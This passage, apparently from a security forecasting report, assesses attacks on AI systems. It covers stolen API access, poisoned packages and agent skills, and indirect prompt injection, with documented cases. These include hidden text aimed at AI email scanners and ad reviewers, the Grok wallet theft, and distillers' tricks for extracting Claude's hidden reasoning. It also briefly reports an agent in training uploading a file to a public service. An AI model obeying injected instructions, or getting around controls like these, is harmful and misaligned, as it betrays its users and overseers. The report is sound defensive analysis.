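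In March 2026 the developers disclosed another serious flaw in Langflow. Sysdig saw the first attacks on its decoy servers about 20 hours later, before anyone had published a working exploit. The announcement evidently gave attackers enough detail to build one.

Some owners leave AI software open to everyone, so attackers don't always need a flaw. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, a study for the firm Pillar Security, Cohen and Fogel (2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy systems between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. Attempts began within hours of a server appearing on Shodan or Censys, search engines that list machines on the internet. They linked part of the traffic to silver.inc, a site that resold access to more than 30 AI services at 40 to 60 percent off and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

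The 35,000 sessions don't count as "seen in use" because they targeted decoys rather than real victims, but the resale site is evidence that somebody was making money. By late January, 60 percent of the attacks came from a different campaign, which looked for servers using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools and data. These servers may give attackers a way to reach a company's files and databases. Cohen and Fogel think the attackers were preparing to move further into their victims' networks, though the decoys recorded only the search.

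Gateways may be the most attractive AI software for a thief, because they route a company's requests to several AI services and hold the keys to all of them. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google expects criminals to go after flaws in such software. According to a weaker source, *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (Digital Matters, 2026), Amazon found that criminals already use AI agents to look for exposed gateways.

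### Poisoned packages, models and add-ons

Attackers can also plant harmful code in software that developers install. In December 2022, test versions of PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building AI models, installed a malicious package that copied files from developers' machines. In December 2024, attackers hid a cryptocurrency miner in Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package.

Later attacks went after keys. Unit 42 describes poisoned packages on npm, the main store of JavaScript code, that infect whatever the developer publishes next and steal keys from every machine they reach. It warns that two such campaigns, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, stole enough logins to supply resellers for years, though it doesn't say how many were for AI services. In the clearest confirmed case of harm from a poisoned AI package, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used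 gateway, in March 2026. These versions collected keys and passwords, and the AI recruiting company Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

Malicious models have done less confirmed damage. Some model file formats can run code as soon as a developer opens the file. In early 2024 the security firm JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face that used this to do something harmful, though some looked like researchers' experiments. In February 2025 ReversingLabs found two more that the site's scanner had missed, and these also looked like tests. Criminals may prefer packages because a popular one reaches far more machines than a stranger's model.

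Attackers quickly targeted add-ons for AI agents. OpenClaw, a free personal agent that can read files and run commands, became popular in January 2026, and its users share add-ons called skills through a public store. Within weeks, the security firm Koi checked 2,857 skills and judged 341 (12 percent) malicious. Nearly all of these came from one campaign, whose skills told users to install a password stealer presented as a required program. The attackers needed no new technique, because fake installers have fooled people for decades.

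In the same month, the security firm Snyk examined 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 as malicious, or about 2 percent. The two firms sampled at different times and applied different tests, so the true share could have been anywhere in that range. Neither firm counted the people who installed a malicious skill, a number needed to estimate harm. If only scanners downloaded most of the 341 malicious skills, the 12 percent figure is a poor measure of the risk to a typical user.

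### Ratings for the four classes

The table gives dates for the stages and rates the five factors from the attacker's point of view. Each date is the latest that the evidence allows.

| | Stolen access | Jailbreaking | AI software | Packages and add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in use | June 2023 | December 2022, for amusement | September 2023 | December 2022 |
| Repeated for gain | By September 2024 | By May 2024, by sellers | By March 2024 | By March 2026 |
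| Traded | By September 2024 | By May 2024 | By January 2026, as resold access | No clear case |
| Routine | Not yet | No statistics record it | Not yet | Not yet |
| Payoff | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Cash-out route | Good, through resale | Fair, through subscriptions | Fair, through mining and resale | Good, through stolen logins |
| Density of viable targets | Good, since any cloud account will do | Good, since a few models serve everyone | Fair | Fair |
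| Cost to build | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Older methods | Key theft carried over | Open-weight models often do the same job | Server break-ins carried over | Poisoned packages carried over |

Criminals had already succeeded at all four when these ratings were made, so the table can't test whether the factors predict anything. It is more useful for judging what could reverse a trend. Stolen access has the best ratings, but its cash-out route depends on the price of AI. If a subscription to a leading model fell from $200 to $10, few people would risk buying from a thief. Unit 42 notes that many AI services don't limit use and bill later, which gives a thief weeks to run up charges. A spending limit would prevent most of a $1 million loss.

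### Whether old methods shorten the lag

The honeymoon study found that reused code shortened the honeymoon, and reused attack methods should shorten it too. A criminal who already steals cloud keys doesn't need to learn anything new to steal one that also gives access to an AI model.

The dates fit. Amazon opened its AI model service, Bedrock, to all customers in September 2023, and thieves were trying to use it with stolen keys by May 2024, at most about seven months later. By contrast, the theft of Amazon keys to mine cryptocurrency began up to seven and a half years after Amazon launched its cloud. Morin (2026) says in *LLMjacking* that isolated incidents grew into a commercial market faster than Sysdig had expected. Resellers who already had relays running were using stolen access to run DeepSeek-V3 within days of its release, because adding another model to a relay takes very little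 work.

But an old method does not lead to early attacks by itself, as the slow start of theft from Amazon's cloud showed. Similarly, Ray came out in 2017 and needed no special skill to attack, but it had no known attacks until September 2023, when the AI boom had put it on many expensive machines.

The speed also has other possible causes. Mandiant's figures for new flaws show that attackers have become faster against all software, so the 20 hours for Langflow may have nothing to do with AI. Demand for AI rose steeply at the same time, and security firms watched for attacks on AI more closely than anyone watched for attacks on the early cloud. These cases aren't enough to separate the effects, so they don't support a precise multiplier.

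They do support changing the method for estimating dates. For an attack that reuses a familiar method and an existing market, the usual allowance of two to ten months for criminals to get started should shrink to weeks. The estimate of when the attack becomes profitable stays the same, because criminals who know how to steal something still need to find a buyer.

### Whether these count as attacks on AI

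Somebody could object that none of this is really an attack on AI. Unit 42 calls the theft of AI keys a new version of an old technique for stealing computing power. Rapid7 says that every valuable and widely used technology eventually gets a criminal market in stolen accounts. On this view, a company robbed through an old Laravel flaw has a web security problem, and counting the theft as an AI attack only inflates the numbers.

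The objection is right that none of these cases shows criminals have learned to exploit how models work. It is also right that spending caps, short-lived keys and promptly installed software updates would have prevented most of the losses.

A forecast of losses should count stolen AI access even when the thief used an old flaw. An insurer who wants to know what AI adds to a client's risk has to include a $1 million bill for stolen model use, because that bill could not have existed before there were models to rent. Excluding such thefts would omit the largest confirmed losses so far.

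A workable rule is to count an attack if either the entry point or what the attacker gains belongs to an AI system, and to record which. A Laravel break-in that ends in resold Claude access counts because of what the attacker gains. A Langflow server used for denial-of-service attacks counts because of the entry point. The LiteLLM theft counts on both grounds but should appear only once in any total. An infected npm package that steals a developer's bank password doesn't count, even if the developer works on AI.

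These attacks may replace other crime rather than add to it. Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to favour stealing AI access over hijacking machines to mine cryptocurrency. If they do, thefts of AI access could multiply while the number of hijacked cloud accounts stays the same.

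## Rate prompt injection against AI agents

Indirect prompt injection exploits the AI model itself, whereas criminals can steal AI access, break into AI servers or poison a software package without knowing how a model works. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an AI agent that reads them for its user may carry them out. Defenders have discussed the danger for years, but there are few confirmed victims.

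### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as one long text. When an agent summarises somebody's mail, that text includes the developer's rules, the user's request and the messages, and all of it influences what the model does next. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to this arrangement, because nothing reliably separates the instructions from the outside material. If a message contains a sentence that reads like an order, the model may treat it as one.

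The harm from a prompt injection depends on the agent's tools. A model that can only write summaries can at worst write a false one, while an agent that can also search the mailbox and send messages could find a confidential file and send it to a stranger.

SQL injection has a similar cause, since the database can't tell the programmer's words from the visitor's, but programmers have a clean fix for it. In a parameterised query, the website sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's entry separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the slot, so it treats the entry as a value whatever it contains. If someone types a command into an online phone directory, the database searches for that text instead of running it.

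Nobody has built a fix for prompt injection equivalent to the one for SQL injection. Developers can label outside text as untrusted and train the model to ignore orders in it. That lowers the failure rate but doesn't guarantee that the model will respect the label. Khodayari and colleagues found six cases in which a model pointed out the hidden instruction and then obeyed it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compared the two attacks in December 2025 and warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

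Defining a fix is also difficult because people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds, whereas a visitor's entry in a phone directory is never supposed to be a command. People ask agents to install a program as the manual describes, or to pay an invoice by the date printed on it. An agent that ignored every instruction in outside material couldn't do these jobs. An agent therefore has to judge which instructions serve its user, and it can misjudge, much as people do with phishing.

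Companies that sell AI agents largely accept that they can't fully prevent prompt injection. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that it is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. Mick McNeil, who runs Deliverance AI, says in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection. According to Hive Security, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that some attacks on browsing agents are probably permanent.

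Because prompt injection has no fix, it will stay possible, but that doesn't show when criminals will profit from it. SQL injection had a fix from the start, but few websites used it, and criminals still took up to nine years to turn it into large-scale theft.

### From a named flaw to working attacks on products

In September 2022, Twitter users found that they could make a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon its task by directly telling it to. The programmer Simon Willison named the trick prompt injection, after SQL injection. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form and showed it working on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which followed instructions hidden in a web page the user had open. Prompt injection thus reached the "demonstrated" stage three months after ChatGPT's release. A few months later, the security company Lakera released Gandalf, an online game in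 which players use direct prompt injection to try to get a model to reveal a password.

Attacks on widely used products followed in 2025. In June, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it and knew of no affected customers. In October, the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft by putting instructions in GitHub comments and titles, and got them to expose keys and other secrets. *The Hidden Security Crisis in AI Agents* (Daily AI Bites, 2026) reports that all three companies paid him a bounty but none published an advisory. A count of demonstrations based on official advisories would therefore miss his.

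Press reports of hijacked agents also include attacks other than prompt injection. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security showed that any extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's mail, by forging a mouse click that the program never checked. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents this as one of four attacks with a shared flaw. But the flaw here was in the program around the model, and no text misled the model itself, so a forecaster should count it with attacks on AI software.

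### What hidden instructions on the web are for

Khodayari and colleagues measured how common hidden instructions are on the open web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions. Many matches were tutorials and news stories about prompt injection, so they reviewed every match and kept only instructions addressed to an AI system. They found these on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, about one in 124,000.

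Their headline total of 15,387 instances also includes results from Censys and Shodan. They searched those two engines only for pages containing the phrases, so those results have no denominator and shouldn't go into a rate. They consider their counts lower bounds, since the search would miss instances with unusual wording and those in most other languages.

Few of the instructions looked criminal. The largest group, 8,469, told the AI to produce nonsense, such as random numbers. About 4,100 forbade it to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a certain word. Another 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a person, including 48 that promoted job applicants to screening software. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. The site's own operator had added the text in 80 percent of cases. Most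 of the instructions were part of a dispute between website owners and the companies whose programs copy their pages.

Fifty-four of the 363 templates accounted for 95 percent of the cases, so most people had evidently copied their wording. Two thirds of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained an instruction. The practice was therefore well established by late 2024, before most people had an agent that could act on such instructions.

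Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions worked by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, each page in four formats. Small models followed the instructions in up to 8 percent of cases when they received the page as plain text. Commercial models with private weights followed them in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6 percent. These figures are for the crude instructions already on the web, given to models that had no tools, so they don't show how well a carefully written attack would work against an agent.

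Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections. Its results, published in April 2026, included pranks, attempts to influence search results and pleas to leave a site alone, plus a few attempts to steal data or delete files that mostly looked like experiments. Attackers had not adopted the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. But malicious cases rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, and at that pace they would double about every seven and a half months.

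Google repeated the same scan on each edition of the archive, which makes the rise more credible than most trends in this field. But it didn't publish the number of cases, and a 32 percent rise from a few dozen cases would mean little. Neither study covers social media, private messages or email.

Check Point, another security firm, sees what people and programs send to AI tools. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of all prompts it observed. The firm reads this as a sign of indirect injection, because attacks hidden in documents tend to be longer than those that people type. This is an inference from length, and a new jailbreak that people pasted from a forum could produce the same rise.

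### Attempts to get past AI gatekeepers

Criminals have mostly aimed hidden text at AI systems that screen what reaches human victims. A phishing email sent on 6 September 2025, disguised as a Booking.com invoice, contained invisible text telling any language model that the message was harmless (described by the security firm StrongestLayer and reported in SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*). In December 2025 Unit 42 found a page selling fake "military glasses" with hidden text telling AI advertisement reviewers that a compliance team had already approved the page. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes this as the first known case of its kind, but the firm knows of no confirmed success against a reviewer that an advertising company uses.

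Sublime Security, which protects companies' email, sees the same pattern. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the prompt injection they see in real mail tries to make security tools judge an email harmless. Their colleagues Bertiger and Wescott say that under 1 percent is the kind that makes headlines, where hidden text orders an AI to do something forbidden. In their two examples of the common kind, one scam email contained the text of an old Adidas newsletter and another a scene from a romance novel, both invisible to the reader.

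Neither example is prompt injection under the definition used here, because the text gives no instructions and only makes the message look more like ordinary mail. Spammers were padding messages with innocent text to confuse filters twenty years before language models. A count that includes such padding will be many times larger than one that doesn't, so a forecaster should check whether a published figure includes it. Wescott also told IT Brew, "We did not see it work".

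In October 2026 Sublime Security found a fraud that did contain instructions for email agents. The emails went mostly to financial controllers, with invoices for around $88,000 and forged messages from their companies' founders (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). To a human reader, they would look like ordinary invoice fraud, with a 10 percent discount about to expire. Sublime published its report on 26 October, and no loss is known.

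### Pages aimed at agents that can pay

The security firm Zscaler found pages that try to get money directly from AI agents. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake manual for a programming package that doesn't exist. Hidden text told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key and showed them where to pay. The page also asked human developers for the money.

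In a closed test, Zscaler gave 26 models a browser and a payment tool with no spending limit, then sent them to the page. Two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models made the payment. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and claimed to be the official site. Two of the 26 models accepted the claim, each in a different test, but none did when Zscaler also showed them the real site.

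An analyst at Zscaler told SC Media that the small price was probably deliberate, because it would stay within the spending limits people set for their agents. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none matching the page's price. The page also took cards, and outsiders can't see those payments.

*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, reports financial losses, but Zscaler describes none. An AI system wrote the entry's summary. Counting such entries as evidence of victims would have wrongly moved this attack class forward a stage.

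### The few confirmed victims

In February 2026 an attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular coding agent, that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of developers who downloaded it. Days earlier, the researcher Adnan Khan had shown that a stranger could hijack the AI that sorted Cline's bug reports by writing instructions in a report's title, and could then steal the keys for publishing new versions. The attacker apparently used this method. Cline withdrew the version after about eight hours, and nobody has shown that the attacker earned anything.

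The first known theft of money came in May. xAI's chatbot Grok had an account on the social network X, and a service called Bankr had automatically created a cryptocurrency wallet for that account. The attacker first sent the wallet a membership token that gave it more powers, then posted a message in Morse code for Grok to decode. Grok's answer contained an order to transfer money, and Bankr's bot carried it out, as *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) explains. The attacker got three billion units of a small cryptocurrency, which the OECD's entry on the theft, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), values at $150,000 to $200,000.

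Prompt injection typically uses hidden text, but this attacker wrote to Grok openly. The attack still counts as prompt injection because Bankr's bot treated a stranger's words as an order from the wallet's owner. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr says that about 80 percent of the stolen funds came back and the rest is in dispute, which leaves the attacker with about $40,000 at most.

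A larger loss should not be counted as prompt injection, because the agent, called Lobstar Wilde, got the amount of a payment wrong. It sent its whole holding of one cryptocurrency, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Insurers of AI agents should count this loss, but it isn't evidence about attackers.

The security firm Darktrace wrote on 1 May 2026 that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims (*Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler l'IA d'entreprise*). The two cases above put prompt injection at the "seen in use" stage, three years after the first demonstration, but one theft, whose proceeds were mostly returned, is too little evidence for "repeated for gain".

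Some victims of prompt injection may not know they were attacked, because an agent that leaks a file leaves nothing as obvious as a ransom note, and its owner may never check what it did. Published cases would probably also miss any use by spies, as with other attacks by states.

### How often the leading agents fail

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the largest recent test of payment agents. In a public contest with prizes of up to $5,000, people tried to persuade a simulated bank's AI agent to make transfers that its rules forbade. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attempts against 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Under the three sets of rules that allowed payments only to listed recipients, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 trials, or about one in 550.

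Uchibeke also ran the same attacks with a fixed check between the model and the payment tool. The check is ordinary software that compares each payment with a list of permitted recipients. No forbidden transfer got through in 69,297 trials, while more than 25,000 permitted payments did. His company sells such checks, but the result is easy to believe because the software ignores whatever the attacker wrote.

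The successes behind the one-in-550 rate were spread unevenly, so someone who tried 550 times could not count on succeeding. Only 73 of the 2,809 attacks written for these rules beat any model, and only one beat as many as five. Two of the 790 contest sessions behind these attacks produced half of all the forbidden transfers. Most people found nothing that worked, while a few found something that worked repeatedly, usually on one or two models. Theft is therefore likely to come in bursts from one product until its maker blocks the attack, rather than steadily from all products.

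The test has two limits. The contestants talked to the agent directly and did not hide text in something it read. They also wrote nearly all their attempts in one week of March 2026, for the contest's own agent, and had no chance to adapt them to the models in the replay. Someone who spent a month attacking a single current model would probably do better.

A much smaller test did use hidden instructions. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, operate a cryptocurrency wallet on ten tasks, six of which contained a trap. Opus avoided five of the traps, including a false invoice and an instruction to hand over ownership, but proposed a deposit to a fake "bridge" (a service for moving coins between blockchains). Haiku proposed the same deposit and also tried to act on two other traps, but a safety filter blocked it.

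Both models failed on the trap that looked most like ordinary documentation. This is only a hint, because each model ran each task once. The researchers had also told the models that they were in a test, which may have made them more careful. But the result is consistent with why any fix is difficult, since an agent is supposed to follow the manuals it reads.

### Tools on sale and criminals who don't switch

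Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes tools for indirect prompt injection sold on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions, most of them meant to make an assistant send company files to the attacker. An invitation can appear on the victim's calendar without anyone accepting it, so an assistant may read it before the victim does.

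Proofpoint reports advertisements for the tools, which it calls experimental, but doesn't mention any buyers. The "traded" stage requires buyers, so this class of attack hasn't reached it. Proofpoint thinks criminals have too little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Proofpoint and Sublime both sell email protection and would benefit from alarming people, which makes their calm reports more credible.

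Proofpoint's explanation sounds like the work-averse model, in which attackers build a new attack only once the old ones stop earning enough. But the model's formula suggests a different obstacle. If the new attack costs the first month's $150 and each agent brings in $3, as on Zscaler's page, 50 payments would cover the cost. At the patching and discount rates in the earlier example, each additional victim counts as half, so the attacker would start immediately if the new attack could reach about 100 agents that the old fraud couldn't.

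Criminals with a working tool at this price should therefore already be using it, even if their old frauds still earn well. There is no sign that they are, so the obstacle is probably not the cost. Either the tools rarely work, or attackers can't find 100 agents that are able and willing to pay. Zscaler's page has as much evidence for the second problem as for the first. In its tests, 4 of 26 models paid, but the real wallet received no payments of the right amount. Even if more agents paid, a gang would need nearly 17,000 of these $3 payments a month to match the $50,000 that the old fraud earned in the worked example.

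The model does explain where criminals have started. An AI filter that blocks phishing emails reduces what the old fraud earns, which gives attackers a reason to target the filter. They began with email scanners and advertisement reviewers, and hardly ever attacked agents that could hand over money or files. The October invoice fraud also fits the model. Its makers added hidden text to the old fraud, which took almost no effort and might help if an agent read the mail. A forecaster should expect more such additions to familiar frauds before any gang makes prompt injection its main business.

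### Ratings for four kinds of agent

The payoff and the number of victims depend on what an agent can do, so one rating for all agents would hide the differences. The table rates the five factors from the attacker's point of view as of December 2026.

| | Coding agents | Browsing agents | Mail agents | Payment agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Good, since they can reach keys and run code | Fair, depending on which accounts are open | Good, since they can reach company files | Good, since they hold money |
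| Cash-out route | Good, since criminals already resell keys | Fair | Fair, through extortion or sale of data | Good in cryptocurrency, fair by card |
| Density of viable targets | Fair | Poor | Poor, but growing | Poor |
| Cost to build | Good | Good | Good, with tools advertised from $150 a month | Good |
| Older methods | Poisoned packages steal the same keys | Fake shops and phishing work on people | Phishing and invoice fraud work on people | Wallet theft and card fraud |
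| Latest stage | Seen in use, February 2026 | Demonstrated, 2023 | Demonstrated, June 2025 | Seen in use, May 2026 |

Density is the factor that holds back three of the four. TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents* quotes Microsoft's figure that almost 250,000 organisations use agents through Copilot Studio. That figure doesn't measure density, because it includes organisations whose agents never read anything from outside or can't act on what they read. An attacker who wants files from a mail agent needs one that reads outside messages and can act on them. Bertiger and Wescott don't expect many attacks on such agents until people commonly let agents run their mailboxes.

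Coding agents rate highest as targets. Developers already let them run commands on machines that hold valuable keys, and the agents routinely read text from strangers, such as bug reports and the instructions that come with a package. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, reports one such route, a file called AGENTS.md that tells agents how to work on a project. A thief can sell the stolen cloud or AI keys to resellers who already buy them. The attack's main drawback is that a poisoned package steals the same keys without having to fool a model, and also works on developers who don't use agents.

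The four also differ in how easily their owners can protect them. A payment is simple, with an amount and a recipient, so a fixed check like Uchibeke's can stop most theft, and a company that lets an agent spend money has good reason to install one. Cryptocurrency wallets run by hobbyists will probably be the last to get such checks, and both the Grok theft and the Lobstar Wilde loss involved that kind of wallet.

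Checking a coding agent is harder because it writes and runs new programs. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes an OpenAI agent in training that uploaded a workbook to a public file-sharing service because the other agents working with it couldn't open the local copy. A rule against sending files to unlisted destinations would forbid this, but the checking software could not determine from arbitrary code where a file was going.

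## Rate attacks on the models themselves

Prompt injection makes a working model act for an attacker. Four other classes of attack target the model more directly, by copying its abilities (distillation), stealing its weights, corrupting its training data or making it misread an input. Researchers have studied all four for years, but only distillation happens on a large scale. Rival companies do most of it, and they don't need a criminal market.

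### How distillation copies an ability

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher thousands or millions of questions, saves the answers and trains the student to reproduce them. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described the method in 2015 as a way to turn large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. It also works on other companies' models, because the student needs the teacher's answers but not its weights. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train Alpaca, a small chatbot.

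A student model learns more from the teacher model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering, than from the answer alone. For a hard sum, the answer is only one number to imitate, while the reasoning includes every step. This is why AI companies often hide the reasoning or show customers only a summary. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic tested how much this helps by training students on Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning. The student scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, when trained on the full reasoning and 71.8 percent when trained on summaries. Summaries therefore produced a weaker but still capable student. The two scores don't show how much the student learned in total, because that depends on how well it did before training.

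Distillers have extracted Claude's hidden reasoning in several ways, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Operators affiliated with Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, exploited the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its full reasoning. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Another laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

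### How much the laboratories took

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In September it accused seven Chinese laboratories and published volumes for five of them. The last column of the table divides each total by the length of the period it covers.

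| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

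DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, although Moonshot's total is nearly twice as large. The combined total rose from 16 million in February to about 190 million in September. This doesn't prove that distillation grew twelvefold, because the two reports cover different laboratories and periods, and Anthropic improved its detection between them.

An exchange also does not necessarily produce a new training example. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already taken. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. This let it offer customers a better product, and it kept at least some of the exchanges as training data. It also sent customers' private documents and passwords to a company they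 had not chosen.

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 860 a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, a rate an ordinary business customer might reach. Anthropic therefore looks for other signs, such as hundreds of accounts making near-identical requests for the same narrow skill. In February it also matched details of some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

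### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on outputs taken between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI gives away under an open licence. The lists are therefore poor evidence for dating any one campaign, though these errors don't refute the accusation.

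Chinese officials have said more in public than the accused companies. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Beijing had already made that charge in July (AFP, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). The accused companies had not responded by 20 July (Сизов, *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment on Anthropic's September figures (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

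After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, several independent researchers also objected, telling Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that nobody had produced evidence of distillation. Some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic published a detailed report two months later that answers part of the objection. But outsiders can't inspect the account records behind it, and Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls against China.

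Other evidence supports this. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek staff had found ways around its access limits, according to Just Security. In September it also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). The most independent evidence is Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

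It is less clear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. The published figures don't measure the practice across China's AI industry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Reuters reports that the growing use of distillation could weaken the effect of American limits on chip sales to China.

### Whether distillation is an attack

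Both sides are partly right, because the ministry defends the method, which is common and legal, while Anthropic objects mainly to how the companies got the answers. Opening accounts with stolen cards or another company's keys is fraud, whatever the buyer does with the access, and the replay trick gets around a technical control. The comparison with American companies that distil Chinese models is weak because developers who publish a model under an open licence usually allow others to build on it.

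A forecaster can count a campaign as an attack if it used fraud or got around a control. A developer who pays for an ordinary account and trains a model on the answers has broken a contract, and those exchanges belong in a separate count. Without this split, two forecasters' counts for the same year could differ by millions of exchanges.

### Why rival companies came first

A company that copies a model's skill uses it in its own product, so it doesn't have to find a buyer as a thief with a stolen card number does. It also doesn't need many victims, because one strong model is enough. Its engineers already know how to train models, and relays that resell stolen access already existed when it needed them. The alternatives are expensive research and advanced chips, which American export controls make hard to get in China. The risk of arrest is low when the method is legal and the company is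 abroad.

A trade also grew up around distillation. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a review of more than 80 papers and patents that found military researchers distilling US models too.

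Defences can reduce what attackers gain. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that the data distillers harvest from Claude had fallen by about 90 to 99 percent. New customers can no longer edit the conversation that comes before Claude's reasoning, and classifiers block attempts to extract that reasoning. A 90 to 99 percent cut would leave between 1.5 million and 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. Those could still be useful, because Anthropic found in its own research that distillation works with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

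Distillers can also switch to other models. Zhipu gave up on copying Claude Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because it thought their safeguards were weaker. A fall in one company's figures is therefore weak evidence that distillation is falling overall. Companies also lose money by blocking distillation. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

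### Stealing the weights

Stealing the weights gives the thief an exact copy of the model, which he can run privately, study and strip of its safeguards. Querying the model only lets him build an imitation. In 2024 researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models through the public interface for under $20, but not the rest of the weights. To get them all, a thief has to break in or recruit an insider.

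He also has to move a very large file. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each, for example, takes up a terabyte. A fast office connection of 10 gigabits per second could send that out in about 13 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes per second, copying the file takes about 28 hours, which gives its staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025.

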